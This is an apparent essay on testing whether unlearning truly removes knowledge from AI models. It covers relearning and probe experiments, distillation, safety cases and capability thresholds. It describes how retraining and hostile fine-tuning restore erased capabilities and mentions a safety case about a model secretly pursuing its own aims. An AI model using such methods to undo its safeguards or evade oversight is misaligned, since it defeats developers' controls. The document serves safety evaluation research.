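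In the final layer, a newly trained probe misclassified every held-out text. Rupa and Andy warn that an auditor who relied on this score of 0 per cent would wrongly record complete erasure, because swapping the two labels would recover the classes in full. They are right that a score far below chance isn't evidence of erasure. But a simple reversal of the direction that separates the classes can't explain the score, because a new probe trained on correct labels would learn the reversed direction as easily as the original one.

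A more likely cause is that the probe was trained on all but one text and tested on the one left out. Suppose three memorised texts differ from their paraphrases by +1, +1 and −2 along some direction. The average is zero, so there is no common signal. But whichever text is left out, the other two differ in the opposite direction on average, so a probe trained on them misclassifies it. The alignment had pushed the average difference between seven memorised texts and their paraphrases towards zero, which could easily produce this pattern. If so, swapping the labels would help with those seven texts but fail on an eighth text. Testing the probe on memorised texts that weren't used in the alignment would show whether this is the cause.

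There are also too few texts to rank the unlearning methods by their probe scores on Pythia-70M. Those scores are 0.857, 0.929 and 1.000, which match 12, 13 and 14 right answers out of 14. Gradient ascent, which had wrecked the model's output, scored the same as the original model.

The best evidence in the study comes from a tiny network that had memorised nine strings. The researchers trained it to imitate a second network that had seen the same openings but never a fixed continuation. Afterwards it was about as unlikely as the second network to complete the strings. A probe for memorised openings was 100 per cent accurate on the first network before this training and 92 per cent accurate after it, compared with 66 per cent on the second network, so about three quarters of the first network's original advantage remained. However, the probe detected only that an opening had once been memorised,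 not how the string continued.

Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a model against their own decoders, using a method called PARS. On TOFU, the share of the model's answers that contained the right information was 13.0 per cent after PARS, compared with 18.6 after NPO and 26.7 for the original model. When they scored the most revealing of 64 sampled answers, the figures were 73.7, 75.9 and 84.3. With repeated sampling, PARS reduced the information revealed only slightly more than NPO did.

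### Behaviour that changes before the representations

Most of these difficulties arise because nobody knows exactly what the model learned. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, avoided them by using an invented grammar. Each sequence begins as one symbol, which a rule replaces with a pair of symbols. Further rules replace each of those with another pair, and after four levels the sequence has 16 symbols. At every level, each of the 24 possible symbols has six pairs that can replace it, which are in effect synonyms for it. The researchers trained small networks on the full grammar, then continued training on sequences that used only three of the six pairs for each symbol. They didn't penalise the deleted rules, which were only absent from the new training data.

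At first, about half of the rules the networks used in their own sequences were ones the researchers had deleted, but that share quickly fell to almost zero. To test whether the networks still encoded what the deleted pairs stood for, the researchers trained linear probes on the networks' activations to identify which symbol a group of tokens stood for. They trained the probes only on sequences that used the kept rules, then tested them on sequences in which a deleted pair stood for the same symbol.

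This design addresses the main worry about probes, which is that the probe might learn the answer from its own labels. The probe never saw a deleted pair, and it couldn't work out the pair's meaning from the input alone because the researchers had assigned pairs to symbols at random. It can succeed only if the network treats the deleted pair like its synonyms, and a network that had never been trained on the pair would have almost no basis for doing so. The probe's accuracy stayed close to 100 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent by chance, long after the deleted rules had disappeared from the output. It fell only after orders of magnitude more training.

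Luo and colleagues also showed that the networks still used this information, which a fair probe could read even though it was absent from their output. They gave the networks contexts written with deleted rules and measured how well the networks predicted a final symbol that followed the kept rules. The predictions stayed close to the best possible for about as long as the representations lasted.

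The two changes seem to have different causes. When the researchers varied the learning rate over a tenfold range, the time deleted rules took to disappear from the output was inversely proportional to the rate, while the time the representations took to decay was inversely proportional to its square. A steady push on the weights would produce the first pattern, and an accumulation of random steps would produce the second. The researchers also altered the training so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely. The representations decayed on the same schedule, so the continued suppression of the deleted rules didn't cause the decay.

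This was ordinary further training on a narrower range of text. Methods such as NPO and RMU train directly against the unwanted material, so the timing of the changes may differ. The gap between the two changes can also be much smaller. When the researchers trained a 34-million-parameter model on mixed English and French and then on English alone, it stopped writing French well before step 100, and its ability to tell a coherent French sentence from a shuffled one began to fade soon after step 100.

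Further training doesn't always remove the representations. When the researchers added a strong enough pull towards the original weights, the probe's accuracy on the invented grammar stayed close to 100 per cent throughout training, which ran for up to ten million steps, while the deleted rules remained almost absent from the output.

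## Training on some examples and testing on others

Luo and colleagues could trust their probe because its training labels couldn't have taught it the symbol pairs it later had to identify. A tester can apply the same principle to the model itself by retraining it on some of the facts targeted for removal, then asking about others that nobody could infer from the first group. If the model answers those correctly, the answers must have been in its weights before the retraining.

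Ordinary relearning tests don't separate the training examples from the test examples. According to *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, if a little further training easily restores a model's original behaviour, this suggests that the information was only suppressed. But most of the never-trained classifiers in Yong and colleagues' experiment also passed a test of this kind.

### Facts that don't give each other away

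Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the original model's weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if the mutual information between the last of these and the answer is zero:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948, but if it were 1949, the weights after unlearning should be the same, apart from the randomness of training. The definition applies only to answers that are practically impossible to guess.

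To estimate whether an unlearning method has removed facts from a model, researchers randomly split the facts to be forgotten into two groups, T and V. They unlearn both groups, retrain the model on T and measure its accuracy on V. If unlearning only taught the model to avoid questions about these facts, retraining on T should make it avoid questions about V less often too.

The experiments used three sets of questions about things Llama 3 had learned in pretraining. The first asked for the years of major twentieth-century events. The second came from a general-knowledge test, with each subject area assigned entirely to T or V. The third came from WMDP, a standard question set used as a proxy for weapons-related knowledge, excluding questions that tested a skill or relied on the same information as another question. Each experiment used 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing. The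 experiments compared RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on other text, and training on wrong answers, each at a strength that lowered the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5 per cent.

After retraining, the erased models reached at least 88 per cent of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. On the historical dates, even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on other subjects to 25 per cent, the same as guessing, retraining still brought back most of the forgotten dates.

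The 88 per cent figure is a ratio of two accuracies, both of which include lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60 per cent on four-option questions, 88 per cent of that would be 52.8 per cent. A never-trained model would score 25 per cent by guessing, so the residual score would be (52.8 − 25) / (60 − 25), or 79 per cent. That is still strong evidence that these methods had hidden most of the knowledge.

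### Birthdays that nobody could guess

The design works only if T reveals nothing about V. To be sure of this in at least one case, Deeb and Roger generated random names with random years of birth and trained the model on them before unlearning. They also retrained a model with no earlier training on any of the birthdays. Its best score on V was 31.2 per cent, about six points above chance. Some of that gap is probably luck, since they tried various settings and kept the highest score.

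RMU again left most of the knowledge recoverable. With the other two methods, the retrained models reached less than 35 per cent of the original model's accuracy, so they answered fewer than 35 per cent of the questions correctly. That is close to the never-trained model's score, which suggests that these methods left very little for retraining to recover.

Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by brief extra training are stored more superficially in the weights than facts from pretraining, and are easier to remove. They tested only one dataset of such facts. If they are right, tests like TOFU, which also train the model on invented facts, may make unlearning methods look more effective than they are.

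They also checked that the test could detect knowledge they knew was there. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half. The facts should therefore have remained in the first half. Accuracy fell to 35 per cent on the forgotten birthdays but was 82 per cent on others the model was supposed to keep. Retraining on T quickly restored accuracy on V to 83 per cent. This was a fairly demanding check, because the unlearning had suppressed particular people's birthdays and not birthdays in general.

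Failure to recover V is weaker evidence than success, because a method might hide each fact in a different part of the network. Unlocking the facts in T would then not help recover those in V.

Later studies have adopted the design. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applies it to biology, computer security and the historical dates. Unlearning methods often leave models with different accuracies on the forgotten material, so the rise during retraining is hard to compare between methods. The study therefore also takes models that had the same accuracy before retraining and compares their accuracy on the held-out facts afterwards.

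T doesn't have to contain forgotten facts. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), retraining on questions with the same format but about different people or things can bring the forgotten answers back. The conclusion from an earlier benchmark was that similarity of topic mattered most. If format matters this much, much of what unlearning changes may be the model's tendency to answer a certain kind of question. A tester may also wrongly conclude that the knowledge has gone if her retraining questions have a different format from her test questions.

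### Concepts, styles and skills

Birthdays are independent, because nobody can work out one person's from another's, but photographs of okapis aren't. If a tester retrains an image model on fifty of them and it then draws okapis in new poses, she can't tell whether the model had kept the ability or just learned it from those photographs. Testing on another fifty that were held back doesn't help, since any good photograph of an okapi teaches the model what okapis look like in general. A style is at least as hard to split, because the brushwork in one Van Gogh painting gives the model much of what it needs to reproduce another.

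Skills have the same problem. Deeb and Roger see no easy way to build T and V for coding, for example. Practice on one program teaches loops, debugging and planning, which the model needs for almost any other program. So the best test for hidden facts doesn't directly cover the dangerous capabilities that developers most want to remove, except where those depend on separate facts.

A tester could partly get around this problem in two ways. If a developer erased ten unrelated objects in a single edit, the tester could retrain the model on nine of them, such as parachutes and garbage trucks, and see whether the tenth, such as a fish, came back. The nine would teach the model very little about the tenth. She could also split one concept into details that don't predict each other. For example, she could retrain the model on okapi photographs cropped above the legs, then see whether it draws white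 stripes on the legs. Neither test would be as clean as the birthday test, and both would still need a never-trained model as a check.

### Retraining image models after ESD and UCE

In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) used retraining to test whether concept erasure is reversible. The first version of the study covers two erasure methods, ESD and UCE, and tests them on ten objects and five painters' styles. One test uses DreamBooth, a personalisation technique that trains the model to connect a rare word with a few example pictures. The other reverses ESD's training objective, so that the model learns to move towards the concept. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the object, averaged over the ten objects.

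| Model | ESD | UCE |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.88% | 74.88% |
| Erased | 0.48% | 11.24% |
| Retrained with reversed ESD | 76.68% | 48.80% |
| Retrained with DreamBooth | 46.98% | 58.25% |

Liu and Zhang conclude that both methods suppress the concept but leave the underlying representation largely intact. However, they didn't compare the erased models with one never trained on the concept, and both tests give the model a good deal of information.

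Like a learned word, DreamBooth can teach a model about something it has never seen, so a model without the concept should also improve. Some erased models scored well above the original after DreamBooth. Chain saws appeared in 98.5 per cent of images after UCE and DreamBooth, compared with 77.25 per cent for the original model, and a score for similarity to Caravaggio's style was 0.971 after ESD and DreamBooth, compared with 0.226 for the original. The excess must have come from the example pictures or from a quirk of the scoring, just as some learned words produced more Van Gogh than the original model did. DreamBooth had the opposite effect on golf balls, reducing them from 68.5 per cent of images after UCE to 15 per cent.

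The reversed objective uses no example pictures. To restore churches, it trains the model to predict the noise given by

target = ε̂(zₜ, "building") + γ · [ε̂(zₜ, "church") − ε̂(zₜ, ∅)]

where γ sets the strength. The bracket is the direction in which the word "church" pulls the picture, so everything depends on which model supplies it. Liu and Zhang describe the method as drawing on signals inside the erased model. But ESD works by training the model to steer away from churches when the prompt names one. Its own bracket should therefore point away from churches, and strengthening it ought to make matters worse. The predictions more likely came from the original model, and the notation, which gives them a different symbol from the erased model's weights, fits this. In that case the original was teaching the erased model to draw churches again, and the near-complete recovery after ESD is much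 less surprising.

They also timed the two tests on cassette players, and both took less than seven minutes on one graphics card. This helps show how little time and hardware someone would need to undo an edit. It is poor evidence of retained knowledge, partly because the original model produced recognisable cassette players in only 6.75 per cent of images.

### Measuring the head start

When examples inevitably teach the general case, the tester can still measure whether the erased model learns faster than a model starting without the concept. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables and later relearned them. Even when he could no longer recite a list, he often needed less practice the second time, and he called the reduction *savings*. For a model, the equivalent is

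savings = 1 − (training the erased model needs / training a never-trained model needs)

If the erased model needs 200 steps to reach the target and the never-trained model needs 1,000, savings are 1 − 200/1,000, or 80 per cent. Zero savings means the erased model learns no faster than the never-trained one. A negative value means it learns more slowly, perhaps because the edit damaged it.

This answers one of Deeb and Roger's objections to relearning time, that nobody can say whether a given number of steps is fast or slow without a baseline. Yong and colleagues' SSD classifiers needed 25 to 35 passes, while the never-trained classifiers that succeeded needed 44 to 48, so the savings were between 20 and 48 per cent.

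The value can change a lot with the stopping point. In this invented example, the same two models give three different answers.

| Target accuracy | Erased model | Never-trained model | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 steps | 400 steps | 95% |
| 80% | 200 steps | 1,000 steps | 80% |
| 95% | 1,500 steps | 2,500 steps | 40% |

The retained knowledge comes back early, and then both models have to learn the rest from the examples. A tester should report the whole curve, or at least set the target before seeing the results.

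The training data matter for a similar reason. Examples that state the tested answers can teach both models within a few steps, so a head start is hard to detect. If the training facts are independent of the tested ones, the never-trained model never reaches the target. Savings are then 100 per cent whenever the erased model does reach it, so accuracy on V is more informative than savings.

The learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the weights, causes the most problems. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026), which scores image classifiers by how slowly they relearn, reports that the learning rate must be chosen carefully for the score to distinguish between methods. Some unlearning methods are also designed to slow retraining. A model treated with one of these might need 1,000 steps at one learning rate, the same as a never-trained model,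 but only 150 at another rate where the never-trained model needs 750. The savings would be zero at the first rate and 80 per cent at the second. The tester should search for the best rate for each model separately and compare the best results.

This search has disproved several claims of resistance. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's representations of harmful material to make retraining harder. With an extensive search, they recovered accuracy as high as they got by training the original model. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods and found that none prevented relearning once the researchers had tried enough learning rates.

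A newer method, BECON, does better, at least in the published test. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), the Zephyr model scored 26 per cent on hazardous-biology questions after NPO, and retraining on 60 samples of the forgotten material raised that to 63 per cent. With BECON added, the score rose only to 36 per cent. A model could score that without knowing any biology, since O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46 per cent of such questions right. But the paper compares BECON only with NPO. Training a model that was never trained on the material on the same samples would show whether BECON had removed the head start or made the weights unusually hard to train. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) also requires that a model's general abilities haven't collapsed before it counts as robust.

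### Copying only what the model outputs

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, did compare with never-trained models. They first trained a small language model on English and Korean, and another of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's token probabilities on text in both languages, until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. No unlearning method could do much better on a behavioural test. When they retrained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

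They trained a third model, starting from random weights, to imitate the same English-only model. It learned Korean about as slowly as the model it had copied. Because the imitation training was the same, the bilingual model's head start must have come from its starting weights. An experiment with arithmetic, where the unwanted skills were multiplication and division, showed the same pattern.

Training one model to reproduce another's outputs is called *distillation*. As a remedy, the experiment suggests unlearning first and then distilling the erased model into a fresh network. The new network is trained only on the erased model's outputs, so it can't pick up hidden knowledge that never affects them. Lee and colleagues tried this after three unlearning methods. The distilled models always relearned more slowly than the erased ones, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on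 filtered data.

Whatever still shows in the outputs does transfer. The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic, where the erased model still got 6.8 per cent of multiplication and division problems right and its accuracy on addition and subtraction had fallen to 62 per cent. With the best of the other methods, the figures were 1.3 and 80 per cent.

Distilling into a fresh network takes a lot of computation. A version called UNDO takes less because it only partly scrambles the erased model's weights, then repairs the damage by distillation. More scrambling gives more resistance but takes longer to repair. At its strongest, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the computation and labels for 0.01 per cent of the training data.

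These results come from models with about 100 million parameters and subjects that are easy to separate. On WMDP, with Google's Gemma-2-2B, UNDO also slowed relearning, but it lowered the score on a general-knowledge test by 4.88 per cent, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little distillation, which used text equal to 0.015 per cent of Gemma's original training data. On this more realistic task, they compared UNDO only with other unlearning methods, not with a Gemma trained on filtered data, so we don't know how close it came to a model that had never been trained on the material.

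### Keeping the knowledge in weights that can be deleted

A developer can decide before training where in the network the unwanted knowledge goes. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) do this with a method called selective gradient masking (SGTM), which reserves a small part of each layer for that knowledge. Text labelled as unwanted changes only the reserved weights. When the model trains on text labelled as safe, the reserved part is switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. Unlabelled text can change any of the weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

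They trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and chose biology as the subject to remove. For comparison, they trained one model without the articles a classifier labelled as biology, and a second, strictly filtered model that also saw no articles labelled as medicine, chemistry or the environment. They then retrained each model on biology and measured how much text it needed to return to the baseline level. The last column gives the savings relative to the strictly filtered model, which stands in for a model never trained on biology.

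| Model | Biology text needed | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million tokens | 86% |
| Biology articles filtered out | 85 million tokens | 8% |
| Related subjects filtered out too | 92 million tokens | 0% |
| SGTM | 92 million tokens | 0% |

By this measure, SGTM removed the whole head start, while RMU left most of it. The model without biology articles is arguably the fairer comparison, because SGTM also trained on medicine and chemistry. Against that model, SGTM's savings are −8 per cent, probably because the classifier missed some biology. The filtered model learned from the missed text with all its weights, whereas SGTM tends to store what it learns from such text in the reserved weights, even when the text is unlabelled. In a separate experiment with English and Spanish stories, even a little Spanish that got past the filter quickly made filtering less effective, and SGTM was less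 affected.

The method slowed training on general knowledge by about 6 per cent, and it can't help with a model already trained in the ordinary way. Shilov and colleagues tested it only on small models. In the story experiment, less of the unwanted language leaked into the other weights as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging. But the largest was still about a hundred times smaller than the Llama 3 model that Deeb and Roger used.

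## Matching the definition to the safety claim

An edit that a few minutes of retraining can undo gives very little protection if anyone can download the model's weights, but it may be good enough if people can only send the model messages through a company's website, because they can't retrain it. A removal claim therefore has to specify its context, as a *safety case* does. In *Safety cases at AISI*, the UK AI Security Institute defines a safety case as an organised argument for the safety of an AI system in one specific setting, during training or in use. Britain formally introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

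### Turning the claim into something testable

"The capability has been removed" doesn't tell a tester what to try. A testable version fills in the letters in a sentence like this:

A person of kind A with access B, who supplies material C and puts in at most effort D, achieves outcome E in at most x per cent of attempts, a rate at most y percentage points higher than with comparison F.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes each risk by a threat actor, a harm vector and a target. In one example, the model helps a technical non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The paper then replaces the broad claim that the system can't help attackers with narrower claims that evidence can support, such as that the system scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice on a set of tasks. It also lists *defeaters*, which are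 reasons the evidence might not support a claim.

A removal claim also needs to specify what material was supplied and what comparison was made. Comparing the erased model with a never-trained one shows whether the edit removed what training had added. Comparing a person who has the erased model with a person who has only books and a search engine shows how much the model helps. An erased model can match a never-trained one exactly and still help a burglar a great deal, or it can keep half of what it knew and not help at all because the same information is in every library.

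### Arguing that a model is unable to cause harm

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer and colleagues (2024) explain the possible arguments that an AI system is safe by asking why a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant (inability), be in jail (control), or be honest (trustworthiness), or the head of a security firm may vouch that the diamond is safe (deference). An inability argument has to hold even if the developer publishes the weights and removes every restriction. An edit that only steers a model away from a word is closer to control than to inability.

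Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) distinguishes blocking a capability from removing it. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, and only approved organisations can use Mythos. These restrictions can be described without claiming that the blocked abilities have been removed.

In the inability argument that Clymer and colleagues describe, a red team, a group that plays the attacker, lists the ways someone could use the model to cause harm. The team then designs *proxy tasks*, safer tasks that any model capable of the harmful ones could also do. The model must fail these tasks even after the team fine-tunes it on human demonstrations. The developer must also argue that this fine-tuning reliably brings out what the model can do, that the model will stay incapable for as long as people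 use it, and that the red team is about as resourceful as real attackers.

Training on demonstrations supplies knowledge, so a model's success afterward is poor evidence that an edit left the knowledge in its weights. The source of the knowledge hardly matters for an inability argument, however, because the model is dangerous either way if attackers can get the same demonstrations. The relevant question is then whether an attacker could supply what the test supplied.

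Failure is harder to interpret. Clymer and colleagues point out that fine-tuning may fail to bring out a capability because the data are too few or too uniform, the optimisation goes wrong, or the model would do the task differently from the way demonstrated. They therefore want a *margin of safety*, which a developer can show by finding that the model also fails easier versions of the task. The UK AI Security Institute considers the template by Goemans and colleagues a good argument for systems of low enough capability, but says that confidence in it should fall as test results approach the danger threshold.

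In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues (2024) expect inability arguments to become less central as models improve. Erasure appeals to developers partly because it might let them keep using the argument for one subject while the model improves at everything else. But a better model can also work out more from what users give it, so a developer would have to make the case again for each new model.

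A developer may be able to prevent a harm by removing just one of the things an attacker needs. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a similar argument that Google DeepMind made about its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. To cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, the model would need both the stealth of a top human and enough awareness of its situation, and DeepMind argued that it lacked at least one of them. Removing one requirement works only if nobody can supply the missing part, and a user can paste a missing fact into a prompt more easily than she can supply stealth that way.

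### What developers and the EU ask for as evidence

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* documents that developers' safety policies usually set *capability thresholds*, which are levels of ability that require stronger safeguards. The best threshold definitions limit what the tester may supply. In 2026, while preparing to release its Astra model, OpenAI described its "Critical" threshold for hacking. A model meets this threshold if it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack "given only a high level desired goal". A model that needed an expert to explain the flaw first would meet neither condition. The definition may change, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was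 rewriting its framework in August.

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. When it released ChatGPT agent in 2025, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the High safeguards anyway. A claim that a capability has been removed deserves the same caution when the tests are inconclusive.

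Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) defines its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons by the help a model gives particular people. A model crosses the lower threshold if it significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the world's few leading specialists to develop a new weapon. Anthropic isn't certain that Mythos 5.1 has crossed the lower threshold but treats it as if it has, and judges that it hasn't crossed the higher one.

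Most testers had web search, research tools and an earlier version of the model without the usual safeguards. Experts scored the model's help from 0 to 4, where 0 means nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search. The scale therefore compares a person who has the model with a person who doesn't. The biology experts gave a median score of 2. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0, so the scores evidently depend a lot on the judge. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence independently, notes how much the conclusion depends on this kind of human testing.

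The card also has evidence that an expert tester supplies useful material even when she attaches no document. Anthropic's science fellows found that they had to draw on their expertise to frame questions that produced useful answers. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. A test with experts may therefore overstate what a novice would get from the model.

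The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The European Commission says the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Under the chapter, these providers should test a model at least as skilfully as the people who might misuse it would, and with the tools it will have in use. Safeguards must withstand attacks such as fine-tuning to a degree that suits how the developer releases the model. The developer must also leave a safety margin in case tests fail to bring out the model's full ability, and report the foreseeable conditions under which its case for safety would no longer hold.

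Evaluators should also get adequate access, which can include the activations and the version with the fewest safeguards. According to the chapter, 20 working days is long enough for most evaluations. These requirements all concern what people can make a model do. The activations are there to help evaluators, and a developer doesn't have to show that they contain no trace of a subject. The chapter's comparison model is one that already counts as acceptably safe, not one that was never trained on the subject. A developer can skip outside evaluation of a particular risk if, among other conditions, its model scores no higher than the comparison model on relevant benchmarks.

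### Four views of what should count

A faithful reconstruction is evidence of incomplete erasure only to the extent that the erased model does better than a working image model that never trained on the concept, since that model may reconstruct the picture too, even under TINA+. Some researchers treat any faithful reconstruction as a sign of incomplete erasure. The best reason for doing so is that developers can't foresee every way users will reach a concept, so a test shouldn't depend on the prompt.

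Others count any readable trace in the activations as residual knowledge. This is reasonable when the weights will be public for years, because a later attack may be able to use a trace that no present attack can. Goel and colleagues also found that their residual score helped predict which models were easy to attack. But Yong and colleagues' probe still recognised 45 per cent of aeroplanes when applied to a network retrained without them, so developers cannot be expected to reduce the trace below the level that ordinary training on other data leaves.

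A third view is that only the added help a model gives a misuser matters. This standard fits most safety claims best because it measures something close to the harm. But it is expensive to test, and the result depends on what else is available. If another developer has already released an equally capable model, the next one adds close to no help, so developers can use each release to justify another. The EU's *Safety & Security Chapter* similarly exempts a model from its security requirements if someone has already published the weights of a more capable one. The standard also doesn't help a person whose medical records a model has memorised, since she objects to the disclosure whether or not it helps anyone commit a crime.

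Peng and colleagues hold that an erased model should still use what a reader gives it. This is plainly right for a novel or a biography, but it conflicts with the third view when the supplied text is dangerous. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the unsolved problems for open models, because users can disable any filter a developer puts around the weights. A developer can't promise both that a model will read anything and that it will never help with supplied material, so it has to decide subject by subject.

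### When someone already has the picture

A person who already has a picture gains from a model's reconstruction of it when the output contains something the supplied picture did not. Otherwise, the usual objection to reconstruction tests holds, because the person gets back only a copy of what they had. That copy is usually slightly worse, and even a random network can return a recognisable face.

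Sexual images are the most serious case. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions unlearning as a way to suppress a model's ability to make photorealistic images of nude bodies. When someone starts from an ordinary photograph of a clothed person, the photograph provides the face, but the model has to generate the nudity. A test of unlearning should therefore start from such photographs and measure how often the model adds nudity. Whether the model can reproduce a nude photograph the tester already had is much less relevant.

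A learned word can also produce more than the pictures the tester supplied. Twenty-five pictures of a cartoon character may be enough to produce thousands of new ones in scenes nobody has drawn. A model that was never trained on the character might produce some of these too, in which case they don't show that the edit failed. The rights holder still has a problem, because the user now has new pictures of the character.

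A user who supplies a scientific paper gains nothing if the model repeats it, but she may gain a lot if it explains an unclear passage, adapts the method to her equipment or works out why an attempt failed. Experts who tested Mythos 5.1 described it as a very reliable partner for reviewing and combining published research, all of which they could have found themselves. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search the web better than non-experts and suspect the same may be true of models, though they know of no direct test in large models. If they are right, erasing a model's knowledge of a subject would make it less helpful on that subject even when it has a search engine.

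The objection therefore holds for exact copies, and a tester can apply it to other outputs by ignoring whatever was in the supplied material and scoring the rest. The rest counts against a safety claim whether it came from retained knowledge or general skill. It counts against a removal claim only where a model never trained on the removed knowledge couldn't have produced it.

### Four settings

| Setting | What the claim needs | Too weak alone | Asks too much |
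|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service, text only | Generation from scratch; in-context rederivation from text the named user would have | Requests that use only the name | Reconstruction from computed seeds; linear decodability; resistance to retraining |
| Hosted service with images, documents or search | The same tests with the service's real tools; new content made from supplied examples | Generation from scratch | Failure to return a supplied picture or to use harmless text |
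| Open weights | Every kind of attempt within a stated budget, including relearning | Any test that leaves the weights unchanged | Resistance to unlimited retraining |
| Specific data gone | A match with a model retrained without the data, including after further training | Generation from scratch | Ignorance of what other data teach; no readable trace at all |

On a text-only service, the tests should cover what users do, including rephrasing a request, changing languages and trying many times. Users can also paste in a page from a manual, so the claim has to specify which pages the named user is likely to have. A probe can't show that this user could get an answer, and reconstruction from a seed is irrelevant if she can't set the seed.

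*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that the operator of a hosted service can also add classifiers that block requests or answers. Tests of the complete service then support a control argument. To claim that the edit itself removed a capability, the developer has to repeat the tests with the classifiers switched off. A safety claim about a hosted service also stops applying if someone steals the weights or the company lets customers fine-tune the model.

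When a service accepts images or documents or can search the web, testing generation from scratch covers only a small part of what users can do. The tester should use the same search tool and editing functions as the users. The tester shouldn't fail the model for summarising an article that any literate model could summarise, unless the claim is that the service won't help with that subject at all. The service's operator controls the search tool and can filter its results, which the developer of an open model can't do.

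Openly released weights call for the most demanding tests, because attackers can do everything a tester can. They can train new words, add directions to the activations, remove safeguards and retrain the model. A probe is useful here as an early warning. Requiring that no amount of retraining restore the capability would be unreasonable, because enough retraining would also teach it to a model that had never been trained on it. Casper and colleagues report that the best existing defences withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning when people other than their designers test them. Even an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. A claim that gives the number of steps should therefore also give the money, time and data an attacker would need, because the number alone makes the protection sound greater than it is.

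The developer can't withdraw a published model either, so Goemans and colleagues suggest its safety case may need more foresight. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) looks ahead by examining whether new data that don't overlap with the developer's could give a released model a forbidden capability. Few developers publish evidence even about simpler attacks. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* argues that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it, and favours filtering the training data. Moonshot filtered the data in the later training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the capability largely remained.

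A claim that specific data have been removed needs a different comparison from the other three claims. The erased model should behave like one retrained without those data, so it may still know whatever it could learn from other sources. A model that conspicuously avoids a person's name fails this standard even though it reveals nothing. The developer also needs records of the procedure it ran, because nobody can prove from the weights which data were used in training.

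The law sometimes treats the stored content as the problem, regardless of who gains from it. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting those data from it, or obtaining them through queries, is insignificant, given all the means reasonably likely to be used. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held, in GEMA's case against OpenAI, that song lyrics memorised in a model's weights were copies under copyright law. In the same month the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy", because its weights did not store the photographs. These were first-instance decisions on different facts and statutes, but both depended on what the model contained, and whether it gave a misuser added help was irrelevant. The copyright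 chapter of the EU code covers output instead. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, technical safeguards should minimise the generation of infringing content.

### One lock and several claims

In this invented example, a developer trained a model on the confidential service manual for the Corvane door lock, the model's only source on that lock. The developer then edited the model to stop it helping burglars open the lock. Testers gave groups of 200 adults with no locksmith training two hours to open the lock. The table shows how many succeeded. The groups without AI had the same documents as the others, and in the last row they read the 50 guides themselves.

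| What the group had | No AI | Original | Erased | Never-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text chat, no documents | 4% | 41% | 5% | 5% |
| Chat and a public repair guide to the lock | 22% | 68% | 46% | 45% |
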